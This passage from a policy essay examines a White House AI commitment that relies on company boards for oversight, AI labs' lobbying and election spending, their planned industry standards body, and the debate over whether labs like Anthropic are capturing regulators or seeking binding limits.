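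According to Görgen, the parts that the White House released encourage companies to control their models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The measures are sensible, and the mention of training at least reflects the risk that a model can do harm before release.

The auditor reports to an independent committee, but Zuckerberg explained that this committee is each company's own board. No public authority gets the reports, and the document sets no penalties. At Meta, the auditor would report on Zuckerberg's company to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace. At OpenAI, the reports would go to a board that already oversees the company and shares most of its members with its parent's board. An honest board could still make good use of the reports, but the commitment gives no one else the power to act if the board doesn't.

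*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the agreement as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break it but didn't say what they would be. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but named no members, deadline or powers.

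The government has stronger tools, as the Pentagon's case against Anthropic and the FTC's subpoenas showed. But the commitment doesn't specify when the government would use them, so neither a lab nor the public can know what conduct would trigger them.

### What labs spend on politics

The same labs also help decide what the rules will be. In their US lobbying disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

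Much more money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state ones, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual, not on behalf of OpenAI. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

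Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. A campaign like that can be effective even if it loses, because other legislators will have noticed that sponsoring such a bill can make them targets. If they decide not to introduce one, no filing will show it.

These sums are small next to what the labs spend on computers, and voters can look most of them up. Influence that comes from expertise is harder to trace. Amodei had dinner alone with Trump two days before the White House signing, and the next day he took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Legislators need that kind of help because few of them have staff who understand frontier models. Tern's wording got into the law the same way.

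### Capture, or a request for limits?

Critics think the labs are capturing their regulators, meaning that they get the people who should control the industry to serve it. Their best evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that leaked in October. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous AI, and would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block anything. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

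OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would, among other things, define how labs report incidents. Altman told employees that the labs would have to create it without the government. Görgen objects that companies that concealed their own incidents would be writing the rules for disclosing them. The founders would reply that someone has to write standards while Congress does nothing, and that industry bodies in other fields have produced good ones. But those standards usually become trustworthy when a regulator can enforce them.

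The opposite reading is that some labs want limits they can't escape. In his June essay, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block releases based on mandatory tests. These would cover loss of control and automated AI research as well as weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that his proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that people would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

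That accusation is plausible in general, because a large company can afford testing requirements that would ruin a small one, but it doesn't fit SB 53 well. Anthropic supported the law, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it puts little burden on start-ups.

Amodei answered Calvin by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money: supporting SB 53, delaying Mythos, applying strict biology filters, and clashing with the Pentagon. He also conceded that the company could have handled the draft bill better. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei listed were expensive but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic into several of them.

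Anthropic may sincerely want binding rules and still prefer rules it can live with, worded its own way. The draft bill is damaging because it contrasts with the June essay, in which Amodei publicly asked for a power to block dangerous models. If Calvin reads the bill correctly, it would have made that power very hard to use. There is a respectable reason for a high bar, since a president could misuse a low one to punish a lab that refused to help with surveillance. But quick court review of each order could guard against that without making orders nearly impossible to issue.

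OpenAI's position on regulation is less clear. Its leaders have called for shared limits on superintelligence, while its president helped fund a campaign against state regulation. He donated personally, but a legislator who gets a call from OpenAI may find it hard to separate his donations from the company.

Amodei has proposed a waiting period and a risk assessment before internal deployment. These proposals are the strongest evidence against capture, because they would slow Anthropic's own research. But they deal with what a model might do, and the lab's leaders would still decide what to ask the model to do for them.
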